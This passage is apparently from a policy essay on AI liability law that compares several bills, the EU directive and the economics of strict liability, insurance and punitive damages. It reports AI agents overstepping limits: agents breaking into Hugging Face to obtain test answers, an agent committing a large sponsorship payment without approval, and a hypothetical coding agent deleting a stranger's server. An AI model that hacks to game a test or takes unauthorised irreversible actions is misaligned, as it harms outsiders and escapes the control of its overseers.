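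The bill covers "frontier" models, which must work in at least two domains of human thought, such as language and reasoning. They must also be capable enough that, without meaningful control, they could kill people, cause serious illness or serious physical or mental injury, or disrupt critical infrastructure on a significant scale.

Any model that can hold a sensible conversation passes the breadth test, because it uses both language and reasoning. Apart from the exclusion for single-task models, coverage therefore depends almost entirely on the danger test. That test could include chat models well behind the frontier, since a chatbot does not need to be very advanced to do a vulnerable user severe psychological harm. Once a model is covered, the victim can also sue over lesser harms.

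A company counts as a frontier developer if it has conducted a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a bracketed figure that each state could change, or if it develops a covered model. The compute threshold does little to narrow this definition, because a company that built a dangerous general model with a tenth of that computation would still qualify.

The developer is legally the model's manufacturer. If one company trained the base model and another greatly improved it, both are manufacturers, and so is a developer that released the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the release enabled the harmful use. Distributors and businesses that deploy the model can also be liable. When the model is defective, the victim can recover the whole loss from any of these companies whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to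 count. The companies then divide the damages among themselves based on factors such as how much each contributed to the defect and how much it knew about the risks. The developer usually knows the most, so it would often pay the largest share.

The bill's definition of a developer may cover executives, although no section specifically addresses them. The definition includes any person who controls an AI company through "day-to-day managerial authority" over training or release, and a "person" can be an individual. It exempts passive investors and board members who have no such authority. A court could conclude that a hands-on chief executive is a manufacturer, and so personally liable for a defective model without any finding of gross negligence. That reading would make the bill harsher on executives than Aguirre's own plan. If the drafters meant to cover only parent companies and subsidiaries,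 they should limit the definition explicitly.

### Contracts and missing records

AI developers often use contracts to pass their liability to business customers. A small firm that builds a booking assistant on a large company's model may have to promise to cover the large company's losses if a passenger sues, even though the small firm cannot inspect the training data or change the model's behavior. The bill makes such promises unenforceable. It also voids user agreements that waive claims under the bill or set in advance which state's courts and law apply. In its one-page summary, the Future of Life Institute (2026) presents the ban as protection for small and medium-sized businesses.

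A victim usually cannot know what tests a developer ran or what its engineers saw, so the bill also requires developers to keep records for at least six years after release. These must include logs of the model's behavior, test results, incident reports, and records of who had authority to override the model or shut it down. If a developer cannot produce the records for the relevant period, the court may draw an adverse inference, meaning it may assume the missing records would have hurt the developer's case.

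If a developer says it tested an agent's off switch under realistic conditions but has no record of the test, the court may infer that the test went badly or never happened. This weakens the incentive to avoid testing that a known-propensity rule creates, because a developer that skips a test would have to explain the missing record. It doesn't remove the incentive, because the court need not draw the inference, and a detailed record of a known flaw may still hurt the developer more in court than having no record.

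### Controls that change with autonomy

Whether a model is defective depends partly on whether people could control it, and here the bill grades by autonomy. A court would ask whether the model supported controls that suit the way it operates:

- For a model that works interactively under a person's direction, the person should be able to approve each action or output.
- For a model that works under a person's supervision, somebody should be able to monitor it live and intervene.
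- For a model that works autonomously within a bounded domain, the developer should set its limits and safety constraints at the design stage, and people should still be able to monitor, update and stop it.

The general chat model easily provides the control expected of an interactive system, since its user reads every answer before acting on it. The driverless taxi, if the bill covers it, would need limits on where and in what conditions it drives. These standards are sensible, since nobody could approve every turn of a steering wheel. A person watching a fast system cannot always react before it does harm, so the court would also consider how quickly the model acts and whether its actions can be undone.

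The list omits a model that works autonomously without a bounded domain. Aguirre worries most about such a system, and the coding agent comes close to being one. A victim could argue that the agent is defective because no control on the list suits it. The developer could answer that the list is not exhaustive, or that the customer's instructions created a bounded domain. The bill would be clearer if it explicitly required developers to set boundaries before letting a general agent run unattended.

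### Why the victim still needs a defect

The court would also consider testing, cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse, and warnings when deciding whether the model was defective. The bill does not create liability for harm from a model without defects. Existing state law supplies the basic tests for defects. The tests for design defects often resemble negligence, because the victim has to show that a safer design was reasonably available.

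The model bill differs from Aguirre's plan mainly in how it treats careful developers. A developer might test an agent extensively, set tight limits on it, monitor it and give customers good warnings, and the agent might still find a way around the limits that no engineer could have anticipated. That developer would have a strong defense under the model bill but would have to pay under Aguirre's rules.

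Under the bill, developers would lose some familiar defenses. They could not escape liability by showing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design, and following industry practice or government rules would not by itself protect them. The bill is stricter on this last point than the later stage of Aguirre's plan, in which compliance with an AI agency's rules would become a safe harbor. But the agency rules he has in mind would demand far more than most rules now in force.

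The choice of products liability may be a political compromise. Legislators know this body of law, and insurers and judges have decades of experience with it. But the bill also inherits the law's focus on products that companies sell or distribute, and it does not clearly state that a model run only internally counts as a product. Hugging Face might therefore have no claim under the bill for the damage OpenAI's unreleased research model did in July 2026.

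### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal products liability law for AI. It applies regardless of a system's capability, defining an "artificial intelligence system" as any software that makes or facilitates predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions by using machine learning, statistical models, or other computational methods. This definition covers the coding agent, the protein-structure predictor, and probably a spreadsheet that forecasts sales.

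A claimant can sue a developer on four grounds: careless design, careless instructions or warnings, a broken express promise about the product, or a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous. On the last ground, the developer is strictly liable even if it "exercised all possible care". Aguirre's rule also imposes strict liability, but here the claimant still has to prove the defect.

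The bill's text does not make clear how hard that would be. A claimant alleging negligent design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the actual design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill does not repeat this requirement for strict liability. A claimant's lawyer would therefore plead strict liability and argue that the claimant need not show an alternative design, while the developer would reply that a court cannot recognize a bad design without comparing it to a better one. The answer could decide many cases about agents, since even the engineers may not know what design would prevent a particular behavior.

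Two of the definitions help claimants. The definition of a product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that an ability that emerged in training was not part of the design. The definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury as well as damage to bodies and property, which would remove the limits on claims for such losses that many victims of AI agents face under ordinary negligence law.

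The bill puts less liability on deployers than the Future of Life Institute would. A business that only uses the AI system can have the case against it dismissed if the developer is in court and able to pay. The business is liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, or if the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach. When both contributed to the harm, each is "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The wording is odd because joint and several liability normally covers the whole loss. If a court blamed the developer for 70 percent of a loss and the deployer for 30 percent, and the deployer then went bankrupt, the victim might recover only 70 percent.

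Senators Durbin and Hawley's official summary of the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* adds that claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, and that states could keep stronger protections. The law would apply to every suit filed after enactment, including suits over earlier harm. Foreign developers could not deploy their systems in the United States without naming an agent there to receive legal papers.

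### Two bills about agents

Congress returned to the subject after AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other organizations. The Trump administration prefers existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that holding developers liable under current statutes would work better than new rules. But the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, and it is unclear whose intent a prosecutor should prove when an agent acts by itself. Weil, the law professor who favors strict liability for advanced AI, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame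 unclear*).

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic about civil law. He told a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, that judges could adapt state tort law to AI agents and that the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices might also apply. He still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

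Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed a narrower change, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking law so that both operators and developers could face civil and criminal liability. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a separate standard for each. An operator would be liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases.

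The standard for developers is close to negligence, which is ordinary in a civil suit but low for a crime that could carry a prison sentence. Murphy has said that executives could go to jail. Aguirre would make executives pay only for gross negligence or worse, and Hawley spoke of "reckless" design when he described the plan in September. Congress could keep the lower standard for compensation and require recklessness for a conviction.

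The other bill is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026, according to the Targeted News Service. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A developer would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care. This is the federal proposal closest to what Aguirre asked for.

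### Rhode Island and the European Union

Rhode Island's S 358, a bill introduced in 2025 with a similar aim, would make developers strictly liable when an AI model injures someone who was not using it, if the same conduct by a person would be a tort or a crime. Because the test compares the model with a person, the victim would not have to argue about software design. The test works well for hacking or defamation, which people also commit, but less well for mistakes that no human would make.

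The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Ramakrishnan would similarly let an American jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction.

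The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defense in some cases. The defense could become important for AI, because even the best tests miss some behavior. Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and they cannot claim it for the loss of data they used professionally.

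| Proposal or law | Trigger | Standard of liability | Defendant | Defenses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Harm from almost any AI system | Negligence, plus strict liability for defects | Developer; sometimes the deployer | A deployer's substantial modification was the sole cause; in warning claims, the risk was obvious | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 and referred to the Judiciary Committee |
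| CLAIM Act | Harm from an AI agent | Liability despite reasonable care | Developer | Reasonable care is not a defense | House discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Hacking by an AI agent | Lack of reasonable safeguards for developers; knowledge for operators | Developer and operator | For developers, reasonable safeguards or no reason to know that the agent could hack | Introduced in the Senate by October 1, 2026 |
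| Rhode Island S 358 | Conduct by a model that injures a non-user and would be a tort or crime for a person | Strict liability | Developer | The user intended or should have expected the conduct | Introduced in 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury, or loss of private property or data, from a defective product | Strict liability for defects | Manufacturer; sometimes the importer or others | Nobody could have discovered the defect; it arose after the product left the manufacturer's control | Applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026 |

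The CLAIM Act and the Hawley-Murphy bill use autonomy as a trigger, because they apply to agents rather than to AI in general. Neither sets different duties for different degrees of autonomy. The AI LEAD Act, the Rhode Island bill and the EU directive cover AI in general, although a court applying the directive may consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The Future of Life Institute's model bill is the only one here that uses both generality, to help determine which models it covers, and autonomy, to help determine which controls they need.

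### Sorting cases by the harmful step

A system's stated autonomy may be a poor guide to how much freedom it had when something went wrong. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would therefore use the agent's log of instructions, actions and approvals to place the step that caused the harm in one of three classes. Each class draws on a different part of existing law.

In pure tool use, a person controls each step, as with a calculator or a search engine, and the ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings apply.

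In joint planning, the person and the AI system divide the work, often with the person setting the goal and the agent choosing the means. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, where the client is generally not liable for how the contractor does the job. Sebastian Heyneman, for example, asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Under Yao's rule, a general request for access should not authorize a five-figure payment, and the developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent make such a commitment without asking him. The person can also be the one who acts on the system's output, as when a lawyer files a brief containing case citations that a chatbot invented. The lawyer is mainly to blame if the product carried a clear warning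 that the citations were unverified, but the developer may be liable for negligent misrepresentation if the product presented them as real.

In autonomous drift, the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Yao borrows the doctrine of "frolic and detour", under which an employer usually stops being liable when an employee abandons the job for his own purposes. Yao likewise relieves the user of responsibility and holds the developer strictly liable for designing an agent that could abandon its task without checking back.

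A court would distinguish drift from joint planning by asking whether the log shows a human goal, whether a chain of subgoals or actions connects the harmful step to that goal, and whether the step stayed within the agent's permissions. It would also ask whether the agent took a high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or affects outsiders, without confirmation. A missing confirmation can make the developer liable, but it does not by itself make the case one of drift.

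The scheme would class the Hugging Face breach as joint planning, although it is the best-known case of an agent escaping human control. The agents broke in to get the answers to their test, so the break-in is clearly connected to the goal OpenAI gave them. The classification made no difference in that case because OpenAI was both developer and user. But if a customer's agent did the same thing, the customer would keep some liability under joint planning that it would avoid under drift. A resourceful agent can connect almost any harmful act to its assigned goal, so the drift class may cover far fewer cases than it first appears to.

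The employment analogy also explains only half of Yao's result. It gives a reason to release the user, since an employer is not liable when an employee goes on a frolic. But the victim can then sue the employee, and nobody can sue software, so the case for holding the developer liable has to come from products liability. Yao makes the developer strictly liable for a design defect, which would bring back the dispute about whether a safer design existed.

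The more practical part of the proposal is a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which would require an agent to describe any high-risk action and get a person's approval before taking it. The agent would also have to show how uncertain its advice is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that reveal any tampering. As in the model bill, missing logs could count against the company that controlled them.

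### The coding agent wipes a stranger's server

Suppose the coding agent is moving a company's billing records overnight. It finds an old password in the company's files. The password is for a server at a print shop that once mailed the company's invoices. The agent mistakes the server for a spare machine and deletes everything on it to make room for a backup. The print shop, which has never used an AI agent, loses its customers' orders and $60,000.

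Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the shop's lawyer would first have to show that the agent's model is a frontier model. The model clearly works in several domains, but it would be harder to show that it could seriously disrupt critical infrastructure. Arguing that point would be expensive for a case about some lost printing orders, though the developer's own hacking tests might settle it. If the developer has no records of such tests, the adverse inference may not help at this stage, because it applies to the factors that show a defect, not to the definition of a covered model.

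The shop would have a good case that the agent was defective, because its developer could have confined it to servers that the engineer named or made it ask before deleting anything on a new machine. The company would probably be liable too if leaving the password in its files was a proximate cause of the loss, and the shop could then recover the full amount from either the developer or the company. The type of loss is a more serious obstacle, because the bill does not define which losses count. State law would decide whether deleted files are damaged property or a purely financial loss, which products liability may not cover.

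The AI LEAD Act would suit the shop better. It covers the agent regardless of its abilities and counts financial injury as harm. The shop could point to a feasible alternative design, because some coding agents already ask for approval before running commands. It could also ask the court to infer a defect from the accident itself, since a properly designed agent does not ordinarily wipe a stranger's server. The company's old password would not block that inference unless it was the sole cause of the accident.

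However, the company could probably get out of the federal case. It used the agent as the developer intended, so if the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss the company at its request. The shop could still try to sue the company for negligence under state law. If the shop were a limited company in Lyon, it would have no claim under the EU directive and would have to rely on ordinary French liability law.

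## Whether graded liability would move firms from agents to tools

Aguirre wants liability to change what companies build, as well as to compensate for past losses like the print shop's. If strict liability applies to capable general agents but not to narrow or passive tools, more companies may choose to build tools. How many would do so depends on what each liability rule makes a company pay for and whether the company can pay.

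### Care and activity

Shavell, in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), distinguished how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. His main example is driving. Under negligence, a driver who takes proper care owes nothing if he hits a pedestrian anyway. This gives him good reason to drive carefully but no reason to consider the risk to pedestrians when deciding whether to drive, so he drives too much. Under strict liability, he pays for every accident he causes, so he takes the same care and also gives up trips that are worth less to him than the danger they create.

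For businesses, the effect works through prices. If careful taxi companies do not pay for the accidents that still happen, fares are too low and people take too many taxis. Strict liability raises fares by the expected cost of those accidents.

Shavell's later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), puts this in symbols. Let *x* be the cost of taking proper care on each trip, *p* the chance of an accident despite that care, and *h* the harm an accident does. One more trip costs a careful driver *x* under negligence and *x* + *ph* under strict liability, which is also the trip's cost to society. The rules differ by *ph*, so the choice between them matters most for activities that stay dangerous even when people take proper care.

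### One company, two products

A company choosing between an agent and a tool is in a similar position. Suppose it can earn $10 billion from an agent or $6 billion from a tool, after paying for every precaution a court would expect. The agent still has a 1 percent chance of doing $500 billion of harm to other people, while the tool, for simplicity, does none.

Under negligence, the careful company pays for none of the harm, so it builds the agent. Under strict liability, it has to subtract the expected harm from the agent's value. A 1 percent chance of $500 billion in harm comes to $5 billion, which makes the agent worth less than the tool if the company could pay the full $500 billion. If it has only $100 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so it subtracts $1 billion and still builds the agent.

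| Rule | Value of the agent to the company | Value of the tool | The company builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $10 billion | $6 billion | The agent |
| Strict liability, unlimited funds | 10 − 5 = $5 billion | $6 billion | The tool |
| Strict liability, $100 billion in funds | 10 − 1 = $9 billion | $6 billion | The agent |

The company gives up $4 billion by choosing the tool. It will do that only if 1 percent of what it could be forced to pay is more than $4 billion, so the full amount would have to be more than $400 billion.

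Ramakrishnan would dispute the first row. He argues that releasing a dangerous system can be negligent, whereas Weil thinks negligence law cannot cover the decision to build one. Ramakrishnan cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision, *Lance v. Wyeth*, under which a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In the example, choosing the tool would cost $4 billion and prevent $5 billion of expected harm. A jury that believed those numbers could find it unreasonable to release the agent.

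But the precedent concerns a drug that nobody should take, while the agent is worth a great deal to its buyers. Courts also rarely blame a company for selling one useful kind of product instead of another. For example, motorcycle makers do not have to switch to cars, even though motorcycles are more dangerous. Negligence law may well deter the worst releases, but it probably would not make this company choose the tool.

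Suppose the agent also creates $3 billion of public benefit that the company cannot charge for, perhaps by fixing flaws in widely used free software. The agent is then worth 10 + 3 − 5 = $8 billion to society, and the tool is worth $6 billion. But a company that must pay for all the harm would still make $5 billion from the agent and $6 billion from the tool, so it builds the tool. Full liability therefore leads to the worse outcome, as it would for any uncaptured benefit above $1 billion. This example illustrates Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability.

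Grading can cause a separate error because tools also do harm. For example, the tool might be a chatbot that does $2 billion of expected harm to vulnerable users, again leaving out the public benefit. If both products carried strict liability, a company with unlimited funds would compare $5 billion from the agent with $4 billion from the chatbot and build the agent, which is also better for society. If only the agent carries strict liability, the chatbot is worth $6 billion to the company, so it builds the chatbot instead. A lighter rule for tools is therefore a good idea only if tools are much safer.

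### Harm larger than the company

Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it may do. Ramakrishnan argues that such a company has a better incentive to take care under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, a company bankrupted by a disaster loses the same amount regardless of how large the disaster was or how hard the company tried to prevent it. Under negligence, taking more care may persuade a jury to find the company not liable.

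Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause $200 billion of harm. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and leave a 1 percent risk, advanced ones cost $50 million and leave 0.5 percent, and comprehensive ones cost $200 million and leave 0.1 percent. He says that negligence liability would give the developer a significant incentive to buy both the advanced and the comprehensive measures.

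His numbers support this for the advanced package only. Under strict liability, the basic package costs the developer $60 million, which is its price plus a 1 percent chance of losing $5 billion. The advanced package costs $75 million, so the developer stays with the basic one. If courts accept the advanced package as reasonable care, its cost falls to $50 million under negligence, and the developer buys it. But if courts demand the comprehensive package, which costs $200 million, the developer chooses the basic package and accepts being negligent, because that still costs only $60 million. Shavell reaches the same general result: negligence still works when a company's assets fall somewhat short of the harm, but not when they fall far short.

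Ramakrishnan points out that a developer facing a ruinous judgment after a disaster may also take new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, because it has little left to lose. For an AI company, that could mean racing to build a more powerful system.

Strict liability should work better for smaller and more frequent losses, such as wiped servers and unauthorized purchases. If the agent in the example caused $5 billion of harm through thousands of such accidents, a company with $100 billion could pay for all of them, so it would build the tool instead.

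### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require the company to insure the agent. Full cover for a $500 billion disaster would cost at least $5 billion, so the company would choose the tool. Shavell adds that the insurer must be able to see how careful the company is and set the premium accordingly. If it cannot, compulsory insurance may reduce care, because the company pays the same premium however careful it is.

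In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil says that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, so a law that required $500 billion of cover would in effect ban the agent. Requiring $10 billion would add about $100 million to the company's costs, far too little to change its choice.

AI companies have much less cover than that. According to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), OpenAI had insured itself for perhaps $300 million against emerging AI risks, though accounts differed. It had raised $60 billion from investors, and both it and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. Anthropic has since warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds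 that the company's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Insurers worry more about many losses at once than about one large loss. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* reports that Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, said insurers could absorb one $400 million loss, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by one AI provider's mistake. House fires mostly happen independently, so an insurer can predict how many it will pay for in a year, but a flaw in a popular model could affect every customer on the same day.

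Insurers have responded by excluding AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, issued three optional exclusions dated January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an insurer, wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. According to S&P Global, Berkley, AIG and Great American were among the insurers that asked regulators for permission to limit AI claims.

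In July 2026, Verisk still did not know how many insurers had adopted its wording. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) quotes a lawyer who expects rapid adoption in most types of policy but thinks some insurers will charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described the exclusions as spreading and most business customers as unaware of them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers expressly cover some losses, exclude some, and leave some to older policies that do not mention AI.

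These exclusions do not favor tools, so a business that replaced its agent with a chatbot would not get its cover back. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces Verisk's definition of generative AI, which covers any trained model with "the ability to create content or responses". The chat model and the coding agent both fit this definition, and an insurer could argue that the protein predictor does too.

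Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build an AI insurance market. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would instead let insurability influence the liability rule. He would hold businesses liable regardless of fault only where the remaining risk is suitable, which depends partly on who can reduce it and who can insure it. AI financial advice does not qualify, because a market crash hurts all clients at once and no adviser can prevent it. A rare catastrophe caused by a widely used agent would be just as hard to insure, although the agent's developer could do more to prevent it.

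### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, when companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them and insurers would cover only a small part of the risk. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the current version, the operator of each large reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large American reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor. Liability is capped at the total of the two layers, roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides whether to provide more. After the most serious accidents, operators must give up most of their defenses, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

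An AI version of the nuclear industry's pool would guarantee victims more money than they can count on now. It would also give companies a reason to watch one another, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. Nuclear operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. However, the nuclear pool draws on more than 90 reactors, while only a handful of companies build frontier models.

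The Price-Anderson Act is a poor model for moving companies away from agents, because Congress passed it to get reactors built. With liability capped at $16 billion, the agent in the example would cost its developer at most $160 million in expected damages. Removing the cap would again leave some companies liable for more than they can pay.

### Punitive damages and personal liability

Weil would charge companies for uninsurable disasters before they happen. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the jury would add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took. These damages would be largest where preventing the smaller accident would also have made the disaster less likely. Shavell's survey supports a similar rule for companies that often escape liability. If a company is held liable for only one in four of the harms it causes, a court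 should make it pay four times the harm in that case.

In the example, a company with $100 billion avoids $4 billion of the agent's expected cost. Suppose the same flaw has a 10 percent chance of causing a separate $1 billion accident. A court could restore the missing $4 billion of expected cost by adding $40 billion in punitive damages for that accident. The agent would then be worth about $4.9 billion to the company, which would build the tool instead.

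This works only if smaller accidents are common enough. If the chance of a smaller accident were 2 percent, the court would have to add $200 billion in damages, twice what the company has. If the first accident is the catastrophe, there is no earlier case in which to award damages.

American law is also an obstacle. Weil acknowledges that courts now require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and that the Constitution limits their size. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and the award in the example is 40 times. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and experts disagree enormously about such estimates. Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. Random errors would average out, but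 if juries generally estimated the risk at a tenth of its real size, companies would pay a tenth of what they should.

Aguirre also proposes making executives personally liable, and Ramakrishnan suggests narrower conditions for this liability that legislatures might consider. After a catastrophe for which a company is legally responsible, its directors and officers would have to pay if the company had not hired credible independent experts to investigate such risks. They might also have to pay if the company had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that could plausibly have prevented the harm.

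Rules like these seem better suited to making an agent safer than to stopping its development, because an executive can satisfy them by hiring the experts. Companies usually buy liability insurance for their executives, which would weaken the threat. Berkley's exclusion would restore some of the threat, since it applies to policies for directors and officers.

### Implants, vaccines and light aircraft

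No study has measured whether strict liability moves AI companies from agents to tools, but there is some evidence from other industries, and the best documented case is medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and many patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in them. Patients also sued the suppliers of silicone for breast implants. Suppliers then began to withdraw from the whole implant market.

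*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It excludes jaw and breast implants, which had caused the lawsuits, to measure the effect on other implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to the other devices. Patenting by American firms also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which could more easily buy polymers elsewhere, and this is evidence against weaker demand as the explanation. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

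A company that supplies a general model to hundreds of startups is in a similar position to DuPont. If joint and several liability made it pay for accidents caused by the startups' agents, it might stop serving startups that build agents and continue to serve those that build tools. But implants were a small part of DuPont's business, so it could abandon them at little cost. A leading AI company would find it much harder to abandon agents.

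Liability can encourage innovation as well as reduce it, because it rewards companies for inventing safer products. Galasso and Luo cite a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, in which large American firms that spent more on liability insurance also tended to spend more on research. This correlation may exist simply because riskier industries need more of both. Galasso and Luo's own earlier work is stronger evidence, since it found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. Their newer study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits led both the defendants and other firms to launch fewer products in the affected device categories, but not in other categories. Patenting did not slow, so companies can keep inventing while they change what they sell.

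Two of the three American makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough left the market because of liability. Makers of the vaccine faced nine product liability suits between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). The remaining maker, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. In 1986 Congress restricted lawsuits and created a fund, paid for by a tax on vaccines, that compensates injured children without proof of fault. Japan had used a version with fewer side effects since 1981, but American regulators did not approve one for infants until 1996, long after the two makers had withdrawn.

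These companies withdrew even though they could not have paid every possible claim, because lawsuits over the vaccine were almost certain and the profit from it was small compared with everything else a large drug company could lose. This is consistent with the worked example, where the agent has a 1 percent chance of disaster and brings a large profit, so fear of bankruptcy has much less effect.

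The makers of light aircraft also blamed lawsuits for their decline. American factories shipped 17,811 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, and Cessna stopped building single-engine piston planes in 1986. A 1994 law barred most suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Cessna then resumed production, and shipments reached 2,816 in 2000, still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. Fuel prices, interest rates and a large supply of used planes had also affected sales. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that planes had fewer accidents once they passed the age limit, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the maker. Users of an AI agent can also prevent some accidents, for instance by limiting which passwords it can reach, so making the developer pay for every accident could make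 users careless.

### The incentive not to investigate

Ramakrishnan's most serious criticism is that every form of liability gives developers a reason to avoid studying their models' dangers. Such research creates documents that may help a victim's lawyer prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same reason to avoid research. Society depends unusually heavily on AI companies to discover the risks of their own products because they employ so many of the leading experts.

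One reply is that strict liability should help, since a company that must pay whether or not it was careless gains nothing from ignorance. Weil similarly argues that liability gives the task of making systems safe to the companies that know most about them. In the example, research that halved the risk of disaster would save a company with unlimited funds $2.5 billion. But it would save a company with $100 billion only $500 million, so the argument is again weaker for companies that cannot pay for all the harm they cause.

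Ramakrishnan considers strict liability a partial remedy at most, because evidence of bad conduct would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability could also make companies more reluctant to create evidence of what their models did. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it. If it publishes the model's weights instead, victims of a cyberattack may never prove which model the attacker used. Under negligence, a jury may find such a release careless. Strict liability removes that concern for the developer, so it may favor the riskier form of release.

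Graded liability gives a company that sells a chat model as a passive tool another reason not to test how easily a customer could make the model act alone, because the company could lose the safe harbor over what it finds. Aguirre's requirement of an approved safety case would help, as long as the auditor runs that test itself.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that did not discover and disclose a harmful incident, or that had not hired independent evaluators. He doubts that any such change would be enough and concludes that the law must directly require companies to investigate risks and let outsiders check their work. Weil is open to such rules as long as they do not replace liability.

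### The commercial appeal of agents

This depends on how much more an agent earns than a tool. In the example, the agent earns $4 billion more and its expected harm is $5 billion. If it earned over $5 billion more, even a company with unlimited funds would build the agent under strict liability.

Leading companies would probably give up a lot of profit by selling tools instead of agents. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that put the year's AI spending by big American technology companies at more than $700 billion. Even a 10 percent return on that sum would require $70 billion of profit a year. A company can charge a price closer to a programmer's pay for an agent that finishes the programmer's task than for a chatbot that only gives advice. A company that sold only tools would also lose customers to rivals that sold agents, though it would lose fewer if a liability rule covered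 all of them.

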